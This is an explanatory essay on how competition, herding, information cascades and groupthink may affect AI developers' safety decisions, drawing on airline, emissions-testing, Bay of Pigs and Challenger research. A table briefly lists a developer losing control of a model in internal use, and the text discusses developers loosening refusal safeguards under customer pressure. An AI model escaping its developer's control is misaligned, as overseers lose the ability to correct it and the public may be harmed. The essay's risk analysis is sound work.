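Until 1978 the American government restricted price competition between airlines. Many people feared that lifting the restrictions would make flying less safe, because airlines would save money in ways passengers couldn't see. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found no rise in accident risk after deregulation. Accident rates fell substantially over the whole period. The Federal Aviation Administration kept regulating safety throughout, so the result concerns competition under a strong regulator. It also comes from an industry where an accident can kill the company's own customers and makes the news within hours.

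Rose found that airlines' accident rates tended to be lower when their operating margins (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) had been higher the year before. After accounting for flight length, experience, foreign routes and the harsh conditions in Alaska, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or about 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

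That estimate alone falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Comparing each airline with its own record in other years gives a larger and more precise estimate. This comparison matters because good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, which would link the two even if money had no effect on safety.

The link was strongest among smaller airlines and absent among the largest, which Rose suggests may find it easier to raise money or may face closer inspection. At small airlines, one extra percentage point of margin was also associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, which are hazards that end without serious injury or damage. Competition could therefore make a weak airline less safe by cutting its profits. But Rose measured profits, which can fall for many other reasons, such as a recession.

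A later study of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007, described by the American university BYU, found a more complicated pattern. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's financial results differed from its target, in either direction. Airlines close to their targets were therefore the most dangerous, while those doing much worse than in the recent past were relatively safe. Madsen, who did the analysis, doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target. If he is right, financial pressure can distort people's judgement of what is safe, as the belief explanation holds, and knowing about the danger in general would not protect them.

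Competition can also raise quality in ways that protect people. Bennett and colleagues cite research linking it to better health outcomes, faster delivery and better-stocked shops. Patients have a strong reason to avoid hospitals with poor results if they can see those results. Drivers can also choose between garages, but when they pick one that is lenient on emissions tests, other people breathe the pollution.

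### How far the comparison with AI reaches

Competition seems to help or hurt depending on who suffers from a failure, how soon anyone notices it, and who enforces the rules. AI developers face several kinds of failure, which differ in all three respects.

| Failure | Who suffers most | When outsiders notice | Who enforces safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polluting car passes its test | The public | Rarely | State inspectors who can revoke licences |
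| An airliner crashes | Passengers and crew | At once | Federal Aviation Administration |
| A chatbot gives a customer bad advice | The customer | Often soon | Customers and courts |
| A criminal uses a model in an attack | The public | After the attack | Mainly the developer |
| A developer loses control of a model in internal use | Possibly the public | Perhaps months later | Mainly the developer |

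Everyday chatbot errors most resemble the airline case, and Tsoy's model also predicts that competing businesses will pay for reliability. But no regulator comparable to the Federal Aviation Administration inspects chatbots, so the airlines' good record after 1978 is only partly reassuring.

Criminal misuse is closer to the emissions tests. A user whose request one model refuses can try another, just as a driver can try another garage. But nearly every driver wants a pass, while very few customers want help with a weapon, so a developer loses little business by refusing the worst requests. Commercial pressure is more likely to come from ordinary customers annoyed when a cautious model refuses something harmless. A developer that loosens its safeguards to keep those customers may also let through some requests it should have refused.

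The effect could be larger in AI than the small one in New York, because garages there risked losing their licences and American AI developers don't face that threat. But a famous company with a handful of competitors attracts much more scrutiny than one garage among thousands. AI developers can also compete on price, which the garages could not do, so they may have less reason to compete by being lenient.

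Neither industry offers a good parallel for a training run or the first weeks of internal use, when customers have no products to choose between and the developer's main concern is time. The experiment comes closer because players win its prize by being fast, but they knew the exact risk and could harm only themselves.

The airline research also depended on frequent failures. The airlines in Rose's sample averaged 1.3 accidents a year, and she still had to combine fatal and non-fatal accidents because fatal ones were too rare to give precise results. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. If competition doubled the chance of one from 0.5% to 1% a year, twenty years would still pass without a catastrophe 82% of the time, compared with 90% at the lower rate. A long run of safe years would therefore be almost no evidence about whether competition had doubled the danger.

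## How firms copy one another's risks

AI catastrophes are too rare for a developer to learn much from its own record, so it may look at what its rivals have done. If three competitors have released a new kind of system, a fourth may take this as evidence that such systems are safe, even if its own tests were worrying.

### Three reasons to follow a rival

If a rival releases a model that refuses fewer requests, a developer might loosen its own model because it infers that the refusals were unnecessary. Its managers might instead loosen it because nobody will blame them for a decision that the rest of the industry also made, or because customers are leaving for the rival.

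Only the first two reasons are herding in the strict sense. The third is competition for customers, which also led New York garages to pass polluting cars. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) similarly distinguishes firms that follow others who seem better informed from firms that imitate rivals to keep level with them. A company needs to believe that the looser model is safe only if it is copying its rival because it has learned from it.

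### How a cascade forms

Sensible people can end up copying a mistake, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year. In both models, people choose one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not what they knew.

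Suppose AI firms decide in turn whether to release a new kind of system, which is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each firm runs private tests that give the right answer 70% of the time. It releases the system if it thinks the system is probably safe, and follows its own tests if the evidence is evenly balanced.

1. The first firm releases if its tests look good.
2. The second firm infers from this release that the first firm's tests looked good. If its own tests also look good, it releases. If they look bad, the two results cancel out, so it follows its own and holds back.
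3. If both have released, the third firm knows of two good results. Even if its own result is bad, the system is 70% likely to be safe, so it releases.
4. The fourth firm learns nothing from the third, which would have released either way. It therefore faces the same choice as the third and also releases, as does every later firm.

If the first two firms both release, later firms copy them whatever their own results, which is called an information cascade. The chance that the first two both get good results is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for a safe system and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for an unsafe one, so when both release, they are wrong in 0.09 / 0.58, or about 16%, of cases. In the 1992 model, a firm with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin instead of following its own result. This makes the second release weaker evidence of safety and raises the share of wrong agreements to about 25%.

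A firm that relied only on its own tests would be wrong 30% of the time, so each firm has good reason to copy the others. But the later firms' test results never reach anyone else. If 11 firms shared their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time. An outsider who treated ten releases in a row as ten good test results would estimate the chance of a mistake at about 1 in 4,800, when it would still be 16%.

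A firm with a reputation for good testing can make matters worse. If everyone knows that the first firm's tests are right 75% of the time, the second firm follows it whatever its own tests show, and so do all the others. The whole industry then relies on one firm's result, which is wrong 25% of the time.

No developer would knowingly release a system with a 50% chance of being unsafe, but cascades can also form when the risk is lower. Suppose the chance is 5% and firms release only if they think the risk is lower than that. A firm with a bad test result would put the risk at 11% and not release. After seeing two rivals release, it would put the risk at about 2% and release too.

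### What can break a cascade

A cascade can also spread caution. If two firms hold back a safe system, a third with good results will hold it back too. But the cascade model assumes everyone sees each decision. Outsiders always see a release but may not learn when a company holds a system back, so developers see more evidence for releasing than for waiting.

Because a cascade depends on so few test results, a little new information can end it. In the worked case, one bad result from a public test that is also 70% accurate would make the next firm consult its own tests again. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a New Mexico village where the share of growers using a new hybrid corn rose from zero to 60% in two years, then fell to 3% over the next two because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse.

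A rival's uneventful release is much weaker evidence of safety, at least when it comes to rare disasters. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 16% chance that a rival's system is unsafe, and that an unsafe system would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year. A year without a disaster should lower the firm's 16% estimate only to about 15%.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that people copy in this way when they have something to lose. In field experiments, finance professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own information. Transplant patients have turned down good kidneys because earlier patients on the waiting list had turned them down.

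According to the review, yes-or-no decisions are prone to cascades because they hide small differences in what people know. When people can choose any amount, those differences change what they do, and others can learn from the change. A developer that gives a new model to a few hundred testers may therefore reveal more to its rivals about its confidence than one that simply releases it.

### The most optimistic firm goes first

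The cascade model fixes the order in which firms decide. In practice, the firm that is most confident about a system may release it first. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They assume that several parties each want what is best for everyone and that any one of them can act alone. Each party estimates the value of acting, with random error that makes the estimate as likely to be too high as too low. Whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which is more likely to be far too high when there are more parties.

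If each of N firms independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful release for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose a release is harmful, and its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the firms' errors in estimating it. A single firm would go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one firm goes ahead is about 50% with four firms and 87% with twelve.

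None of these firms is greedy or optimistic by nature. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published it, because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than openness would. The magazine's decision was enough to undo the restraint of all four governments, and one developer could undo the restraint of the others in the same way by publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

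A rational firm would allow for the curse by asking, before it acted, how far to trust its estimate if every other firm had considered the same question and decided not to act. In one of the paper's examples, the firms' errors are as large as the usual variation in true value. If there are two firms, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four firms, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

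The curse can also start a cascade. Suppose twelve firms independently test an unsafe system, again with 70% accuracy. The chance that at least two get good results and release it is about 91%, compared with almost 100% for a safe system. A thirteenth firm that hears of two releases has therefore learned almost nothing, and should still put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 48%. If it doesn't realise that ten other firms ran tests, it will put the chance at 16% and release the system too.

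These numbers hold only if the firms make mistakes independently. If all twelve used the same test with a blind spot, the chance that at least one would release an unsafe system would be no higher than for a single firm. But when the test missed a danger, all twelve would miss it, and no firm would have a different result to alert the others.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the idea to a winner-takes-all race to AGI. In its model, a developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has more reason to hurry as the harm from a catastrophe grows. Competing developers can each sincerely believe that their own system is the safest, though they can't all be right. The developers most afraid of AI may therefore race fastest, even if their own safety research is inadequate.

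Bostrom and colleagues want people in this position to hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for example by following a majority vote. They acknowledge the objection that many people in history did a great deal of good by ignoring the majority. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, presses this objection. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember, and that past scholars may have deferred to authority so much that the curse did some good by offsetting it. The historical objection is weakest for decisions that nobody can reverse. Society can learn from a failed experiment if it can stop it, but it cannot take back a model's published weights.

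### Copying when nothing is hidden

Cascades form because firms see one another's decisions but not the evidence behind them. Publishing test results would help, but *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025) shows that copying can lead a group to settle on one option too early even when its members share everything.

In an online experiment, 2,000 people played hiring managers. Each game had ten managers and lasted 50 rounds. In each round, every manager hired a candidate from one of ten groups, which differed only in the colour of their icons, and found out whether the hire succeeded. Managers earned real bonuses for successful hires. Some saw only their own results, while others also saw every choice and result of the other nine.

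When one group of candidates was the best, managers who shared their results found it sooner and earned 17% more. When all ten groups were equally good, sharing brought no gain, but in more than 78% of these trials a single group still received over half of the hires in the last round. A few lucky early hires had made that group look better, so managers chose it and stopped trying the others.

Ten simulated managers who drew correct statistical conclusions from all the shared results showed a similar but weaker effect. The human managers were not perfectly rational, so the simulation is better evidence that rational copying alone can produce the effect. *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, a later version of the study, reports the same pattern among hiring professionals.

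The managers who converged lost no money, because every group was equally good. Copying harmed only the candidates whom nobody tried. An AI developer's choice of method could do more harm. Two training methods may look equally good in everyday use while one carries a rare danger that hasn't appeared yet. If early luck makes the dangerous method popular, developers see no bad results that would make them switch, and they gain little experience with the other method.

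### Following to protect a reputation

A manager may also copy others without believing they are right. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) show that managers who worry about their standing in the job market can rationally ignore important private information and invest as others do. In their model, able managers tend to reach the same conclusions, so a manager who agrees with others looks more able. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on the paper, show that the model produces herding in nearly all cases even if able managers don't tend to reach the same conclusions.

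Suppose a manager thinks there is a 60% chance that launching a model would be a mistake, and rivals have already launched similar models. Suppose also that a good decision adds 2 points to the manager's reputation, a mistake that everyone else also made subtracts 1, and a mistake made alone subtracts 6.

- If the manager launches, the expected change is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, or +0.2.
- If the manager holds back, it is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6, or −1.2.

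The manager launches despite thinking it is probably a mistake. If being wrong alone lost the manager only 1 point, holding back would be worth +0.8, and the manager would wait. More evidence of danger could also change the decision if it were strong enough to outweigh the penalty for being wrong alone.

Concern for reputation can also delay bad news. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev argue that managers keep failed projects going until a shock hits the whole industry, so that they can "blend in with the crowd" when they give up. An AI developer with a safety problem might likewise wait to admit it until a rival admits a similar one. Its competitors would then lose a warning they could have used.

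Organisations also copy one another to look legitimate. In *Competition or Imitation?*, Barnett, Xiao and Zhou contrast this theory with one in which competition pushes organisations to become different. Both may hold for AI companies, which have reason to make their products distinctive but to resemble one another in practices that customers and officials find hard to judge, such as safety frameworks. A developer could publish a framework because respected companies have one, without having thought much about its thresholds.

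### What AI developers have in common

Developers already use similar methods. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that most leading language systems by 2022 were adaptations of a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. Almost all of these systems could inherit a flaw in one of those models. Similar methods also make agreement between developers less reassuring. In the cascade example, if the second firm's tests had all the same blind spots as the first firm's, two good results would still leave a 30% chance that the system was unsafe, compared with 16% if the tests were independent.

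But similar methods don't prove that developers copied blindly. The hiring managers who shared results also converged when one group really was the best. Companies may all use the same technique because it works better than anything else they have tried.

Choi and colleagues quote Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, who in 2023 spoke of a fear of missing out and the attitude "I need to be in generative AI for generative AI's sake". The remark suggests that some companies were investing in generative AI because others were. It does not show that any developer overrode its own safety tests, and a fear of missing out can be justified by what rivals will do.

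The surge of investment after ChatGPT is probably the clearest case of companies following a leader. Critics say that Google and Chinese companies committed fully only after ChatGPT succeeded. If so, those companies already knew that people wanted such products. Demand can become clear within weeks of a launch, but a rare danger may take years to appear. A company that copies a successful rival therefore knows much more about the likely profits than about the risks.

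AI releases also tend to come close together, as the many launches of September 2026 illustrate. But this happens in low-risk industries too. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* describes Japanese soft-drink makers that launch new products at about the same time and duplicate one another's ranges, far more than American makers do. Firms might launch together because they are learning from their rivals, because they want to keep up with them, or simply because demand is seasonal.

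### Telling imitation from a response to the same news

Developers may act alike because they face the same facts. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab that can release a new model to everyone or give it first to defenders, who protect computer systems, while attackers have only the previous generation. Giving the model to defenders first was the better choice in 95% of simulations for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to the much stronger Mythos Preview, and in at least 80% for other steps in the study. If two labs built similar models and both restricted access at first, each could have made that decision independently.

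The explanations do make different predictions about timing, private opinions and the response to new evidence.

| Why the firm acts like its rivals | When it acts | What its staff privately think | What would change its course |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns from their choices | After they act | The risk is low, whatever their own tests showed | Modest public evidence of danger |
| Its managers protect their reputations | After respected rivals act | They may have doubts | Rivals changing course, or less blame for being wrong alone |
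| It wants to keep its customers | After a rival attracts customers, or just before | They may have doubts | A common rule, or customers who want safer products |
| It responds to the same news | Soon after the news, even if no rival has acted | Their own tests support the decision | New evidence |

The order in which companies act can mislead, because one that takes longer to respond to the same news will look as if it is copying the others. It helps to know whom a company follows as well. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* notes that, according to some theories, firms imitate rivals with similar resources to reduce competition or risk. A developer that imitated others to gain information would have more reason to follow whichever company seemed to know most, even one much larger or smaller than itself.

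The most direct evidence of copying would be a company's test results from before and after a rival's release. If a developer had decided to hold a model back, then released it with no new tests or safeguards after a rival went first, it probably did not make that decision independently. Minutes of the decision could then show whether managers had revised their estimate of the danger or only their estimate of what they would lose by waiting. Outsiders rarely see either kind of record. In the online race experiment, many players seemed to respond to an unsafe move with one of their own, although they had nothing to learn from each other. A run of similar releases is therefore weak evidence that developers have persuaded one another that the systems are safe.

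## What groupthink is and how well the theory has been tested

Managers can misjudge a danger even when their rivals don't influence them. If the few people who decide on a launch talk mostly to one another, they may come to share the same hopes and stop looking for reasons to wait. Irving Janis called this kind of agreement groupthink and blamed it for several disasters in American foreign policy. Later research supports only parts of his theory.

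### Janis's chain of causes

In *Groupthink*, Janis describes group members who suppress their criticism unintentionally, because they have absorbed the group's norms and not because they fear punishment. He says they come to believe in whatever plan the leader or the majority favours.

Janis developed the theory in two books, in 1972 and 1982. It begins with three sets of conditions, as Aldag (2022) explains in *Groupthink*:

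- The group is cohesive, meaning that its members value one another and want to belong. Janis thought groupthink could not occur without this, but that cohesion alone would not cause it.
- The group has structural faults. It may be cut off from outsiders, have a leader who pushes a favoured plan, lack a methodical way of deciding, or consist of people with similar backgrounds and views.
- The situation is stressful. The group may face an outside threat and see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's, or recent failures may have shaken its confidence.

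These conditions make members seek agreement, which leads to eight symptoms. Janis's best-known example is the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961. President John F. Kennedy approved a CIA plan to land a brigade of Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated the brigade within three days. All but one of the examples below come from Kennedy's decision.

| Symptom | Janis's example |
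|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's advisers thought they could keep America's role secret, even after news of the plan began to leak. |
| Explaining away warnings | Before the bombing of North Vietnam, officials predicted that six weeks of it would bring peace talks. If not, they said, four more weeks would. |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Senator William Fulbright told the group about his misgivings. Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions. |
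| Stereotypes of opponents | The advisers thought Castro's air force was so weak that obsolete bombers could destroy it. |
| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt at once and did not ask whether anyone shared it. |
| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who had written a memorandum against the invasion, raised only "a few timid questions" in meetings. |
| Illusion of unanimity | The group seemed to agree, but Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence had very different assumptions about the plan. |
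| Mindguards, who shield the group from unwelcome information | Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told Schlesinger not to press his objections. |

The symptoms lead to seven defects in the decision. The group does not think through its objectives, considers few alternatives, overlooks the risks of its preferred plan and never reconsiders the options it rejected. It also gathers too little information, favours facts that support its choice and makes no plans for setbacks. For example, Kennedy's advisers never questioned the CIA's assumptions about the strength of Castro's forces.

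Janis compared the failures with two good decisions, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and Kennedy's response to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy had mostly the same advisers for the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis, so a lack of talent can't explain the difference. But Janis knew how each decision had turned out, so he may have looked harder for faults in the failures.

### What the experiments found

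*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counts fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first 25 years. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews 11 laboratory experiments from that period. Researchers typically gave small groups a problem, such as ranking the items left after a fire at sea by their value for survival, or deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. They varied one or two of Janis's conditions and recorded how the groups discussed the problem. In some experiments, each member received information that nobody else had, so observers could tell who withheld it.

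Cohesion, which Janis considered the most important condition, has the weakest support. Experimenters tried to create it by putting friends together, telling strangers that their personalities matched, or offering a prize to the best group. Several found no effect. In one 1985 experiment, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more than members of cohesive ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. People may feel freer to disagree with friends. A pooled analysis of nine studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although cohesion may do harm in large groups held together by personal liking.

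The theory's claim about leadership has much better support. In four experiments, groups with a directive or power-seeking leader shared fewer facts, considered fewer solutions, or both. In the 1985 experiment, groups tended to accept a solution that a directive leader had announced early, but members expressed less private agreement with it. They seem to have gone along with the leader without being persuaded.

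A narrower discussion does not necessarily lead to a worse decision. According to Turner and Pratkanis, the experiments on cohesion and leadership found no harm to the groups' performance. Esser reports some evidence that poor procedures cause harm. In one experiment, highly cohesive groups without a good method made the worst decisions, but this pattern appeared only when the researchers regrouped the data by how cohesive members said they felt. In another, groups that had to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority vote.

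Threats rarely made a difference in the laboratory. In one exception, experimenters told cohesive groups that if they performed poorly, a video of their performance would be shown to training classes. These groups decided badly, but similar groups that had an excuse for failing did better. This fits Turner and Pratkanis's own view that members are trying to protect their group's good image.

Aldag describes an especially discouraging test, a role-playing experiment in which Won-Woo Park checked 23 of the theory's predictions in 2000. Two predictions held up, while seven results were statistically significant in the opposite direction to what the theory predicted. With 23 predictions, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

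Aldag notes that Janis meant his theory for extremely stressful decisions, so Janis might have objected that students in a role-play do not feel the pressure that a war cabinet does. This is a fair defence of his claims about threat and stress, but a weaker defence of his claim about cohesion, which also failed to predict groupthink in historical cases.

### What the historical cases add

In the most thorough comparison, Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied ten government decisions in 1992. They used accounts by historians and others to describe how each group had worked, then compared the descriptions with an ideal pattern of groupthink. The results matched Janis's classification of his seven original cases. Structural faults and poor procedures were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, which was linked to the symptoms of groupthink and to poor decision-making. Cohesion and a stressful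 situation were only weakly linked to agreement-seeking. Ten cases are very few for testing a chain of causes, and the people who wrote the accounts knew how each decision had turned out.

Clark McCauley's 1989 re-analysis of Janis's cases likewise found that isolation, similarity among members and a leader who promotes a plan were the best predictors of groupthink. Time pressure did not predict it in either study. A separate study of 19 international crises supports the theory's last step, that flawed decision-making leads to worse outcomes. American decisions with more of the seven defects had worse results for American interests and increased conflict more.

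McCauley also asked whether members had come to believe in the decision or had only gone along with it. He concluded that in two cases, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, they had only gone along. The Bay of Pigs is Janis's most famous example, but it may not fit his own definition of groupthink, because Schlesinger disagreed with the plan and kept quiet.

Political motives may also have mattered. Turner and Pratkanis write that Roderick Kramer suggested the desire to keep political power can produce groupthink in government. A president who backs a risky plan because cancelling it would look weak may see the danger clearly. In that case, the president's incentives would have caused the failure.

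Turner and Pratkanis conclude that no research has supported the complete chain from conditions to symptoms to defects. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to Esser, Aldag and Fuller, who propose a different model of group decisions in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), think a study supports groupthink only if it finds every condition, symptom and defect. Esser treats groupthink as a syndrome that can be present without all its elements. This looser standard makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any failed decision will show a few of the symptoms. Janis rejected the looser standard, writing in 1989 that practically all the symptoms had to be present.

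In 2005, the psychologist Robert Baron argued that the symptoms of groupthink are common in ordinary groups, and that Janis's conditions are not needed to produce them and often do not even strengthen them. He thought the symptoms appear when people identify with a group, the group has a clear norm, and members doubt their own ability to judge. If Baron is right, even a calm, loosely connected committee could show them.

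The best-supported parts of the theory are narrower than its reputation suggests. Leaders who announce a preference tend to limit discussion, and groups without sound procedures probably make worse decisions. Neither finding depends on members being close friends or under great stress.

### Why people may deny bad news together

*Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou (2013), offers a different explanation of how a group can ignore a danger. In its model, everyone receives the same warning, so there is no private evidence to hide, or to infer from other people's choices as people do in an information cascade. People deny the warning because they enjoy hope and suffer from dread while they wait to see what happens.

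As an example with invented numbers, suppose five managers run a project with an 80% chance of being sound. Each manager who works on it adds 2 to the final payoff of all five if the project is sound and subtracts 2 if it is dangerous. Working costs a manager 1. While they wait, managers also feel a quarter of the payoff they expect, as hope if positive and dread if negative.

All five then learn that the project is dangerous. Each can accept the news and stop, or explain it away and carry on. By Bénabou's formulas, a manager's total payoff is as follows:

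| | The other four accept the news and stop | The other four deny it and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| **The manager accepts it and stops** | 0 | −10 |
| **The manager denies it and carries on** | −0.5 | −9.5 |

Denial always costs the manager 3, because working costs 1 and does the manager 2 of damage. What changes is the emotional benefit.

1. If the other four stop, accepting the news brings no dread, because no damage is coming. Denial would let the manager look forward to a payoff of 10, which is worth 2.5 in hope. That is less than 3, so the manager accepts the news.
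2. If the other four carry on, they will do the manager 8 of damage. Accepting the news means feeling 2 of dread about it. Denial removes that dread and adds 1.5 of hope, a benefit of 3.5, so the manager denies the news too.

The hope is weaker in the second case because people who habitually deny bad news can't fully trust their own optimism. The manager goes back to the original 80% chance that the project is sound, so the expected payoff is 6 instead of 10.

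Both outcomes are equilibria. Everyone faces facts if they expect the others to, but if they expect denial, they all carry on and end up with −9.5 each, when they could have had 0. Bénabou also finds cases in which a person would never deny bad news when working alone but always would in a group.

Denial spreads in this way only if colleagues who ignore the warning make things worse for everyone else. Bénabou gives the example of a cautious lender whose staff stay optimistic in a mild recession. Their loans still make money, so their optimism makes the bad news easier for a colleague to accept, an effect he calls group morale. At a bank with huge, risky investments, however, every colleague who ignores the warning increases the eventual loss, which gives the others more to fear and more reason to ignore the warning too.

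For both outcomes to be possible, the harm from other people's denial must also be large enough. Let q be the chance that the project is sound, H and L the payoffs when everyone works on a sound or a dangerous project, and 1 − α the share of a person's payoff that depends on others. The condition is

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L)

In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the condition holds. It is easier to meet when disaster seems unlikely beforehand and when people's fates are closely tied. If the hope or dread the managers felt in advance amounted to less than about 21% of their expected payoff, they would always face facts, and if it amounted to more than 30%, they would always deny them.

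Worse news does not reliably end denial. It makes carrying on more harmful, which can lead people to face the facts, but it also gives them more to dread. When people depend heavily on one another, a more serious warning can push a realistic group into denial. Staff tend to adopt their leaders' realism or denial because leaders' mistakes hurt staff more than staff's mistakes hurt leaders. This fits the experiments on leadership, although they did not measure hope or dread.

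Bénabou cites evidence that individuals treat bad news this way. People who learned how they ranked on an intelligence test adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact score. Near the peak of the American housing bubble, mid-level managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house. They were risking their own money, so many probably believed prices would keep rising. Bénabou acknowledges that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm or market.

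### Other ways a group can go wrong

Group polarisation is the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction its members already lean. Suppose five managers each know two arguments for a launch and one against. If the arguments for are all different but the argument against is the same, then after a full discussion each manager knows ten arguments for and one against. They may then favour the launch more strongly, even though nobody hid a doubt or tried to preserve harmony. The shift is reasonable if the arguments are sound and independent, but misleading if the managers collected them because they already wanted to launch.

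People may also take a stronger position to show they are good members of the group. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) suggests that a "runaway norm" of this general kind influenced both Kennedy's advisory group and President Richard Nixon's advisers during Watergate.

In pluralistic ignorance, members of a group have doubts but hide them. Aldag traces the idea to a 1932 study by Richard Schanck. If six of ten people in a meeting doubt a plan, one open objection might be enough to get the other five to speak up. The same objection would achieve much less in a group whose members had really been convinced. Aldag argues that if groupthink only means seeking too much agreement, it adds nothing to older ideas like this one.

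What Diane Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance develops over months or years and does not need a close-knit group or even a meeting. Once people have accepted one warning sign, a slightly worse one looks like a small step. Kroll, Smart and colleagues describe a related failure in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), involving the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. Overconfidence in the design led people to ignore or discount earlier incidents.

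### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape from a booster rocket. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was much colder. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

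The evidence for groupthink in the Challenger accident comes largely from the report of the presidential commission that investigated it. In a 1989 study, Esser and a colleague found 88 statements in the report that bore on Janis's conditions, symptoms and defects. Twice as many pointed to groupthink as against it, and the proportion pointing to groupthink rose during the 24 hours before the launch. In 1991, Moorhead, Ference and Neck, who also relied mainly on the commission's report, found all eight symptoms. When Esser returned to the case in 1995, he found only five, leaving out invulnerability, morality and stereotyping. The symptoms are not precise enough to provide a strong test of the theory, since researchers using the same report disagreed about three of the eight.

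The setting was also unlike Janis's close-knit circle. Participants from NASA and Thiokol spoke by telephone from several sites, and Turner and Pratkanis note that the 1989 study found little evidence of the mutual liking that researchers usually take as a sign of cohesion. At first the engineers openly opposed the launch rather than censoring themselves. The final decision looks more like groupthink, because a few managers settled it among themselves under pressure from an important customer.

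Vaughan reached a different conclusion in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She found that engineers and managers had followed NASA's accepted rules. They had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights, analysed the damage and formally accepted it as a tolerable risk. Each safe return then seemed to confirm their judgement. When engineers warned about the cold on the evening before the launch, they needed hard data to justify a change of course under the norms of NASA's engineering culture. Their data did not clearly link damage to cold, because O-rings had also been damaged on a warm day, so the warning did not meet the standards they shared with the managers.

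Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before *Challenger*'s last one. If the risk of disaster had been one in 25 on every flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened about 38% of the time. The safe flights were therefore weak evidence that the risk was low, but a group could have overestimated the strength of that evidence without suppressing criticism.

The two accounts differ on what would have stopped the launch. If groupthink was to blame, a more open discussion that evening might have been enough. If Vaughan is right, NASA needed to change its standard of proof much earlier, so that engineers had to show that a cold launch was safe, not that it was dangerous. Her account better explains why a risk that engineers had studied for years remained acceptable. It still allows that pressure played some part on the last evening, when Thiokol's managers changed their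 minds without new evidence. Kroll and colleagues add that different teams at NASA and its contractors knew parts of the problem but the organisation failed to combine what they knew, which can happen even if everyone speaks freely.

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, 17 years after the first. Bénabou quotes the investigators' finding that "optimistic organizational thinking" had undermined effective decisions in that case too. Because the problem recurred after so long, the organisation's habits seem a more likely cause than the dynamics of one group.

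### How a race could encourage groupthink

None of these studies tested whether a race between companies causes groupthink, so the connection is an inference. The connection is plausible because a race could create several of Janis's conditions at once.

Time pressure did not predict groupthink in the two historical comparisons, but it could still do harm indirectly. A company in a hurry may shorten its reviews, consult fewer experts and accept the leader's plan, and there is stronger evidence linking poor procedures and one-sided leadership to groupthink. Kroll and colleagues see relentless rush work and a culture of "no bad news" across the technology industry. They also describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new system in its 737 MAX 8 airliner, which later had fatal accidents. That case shows how competition can weaken a company's procedures, but not whether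 its managers believed the aircraft was safe.

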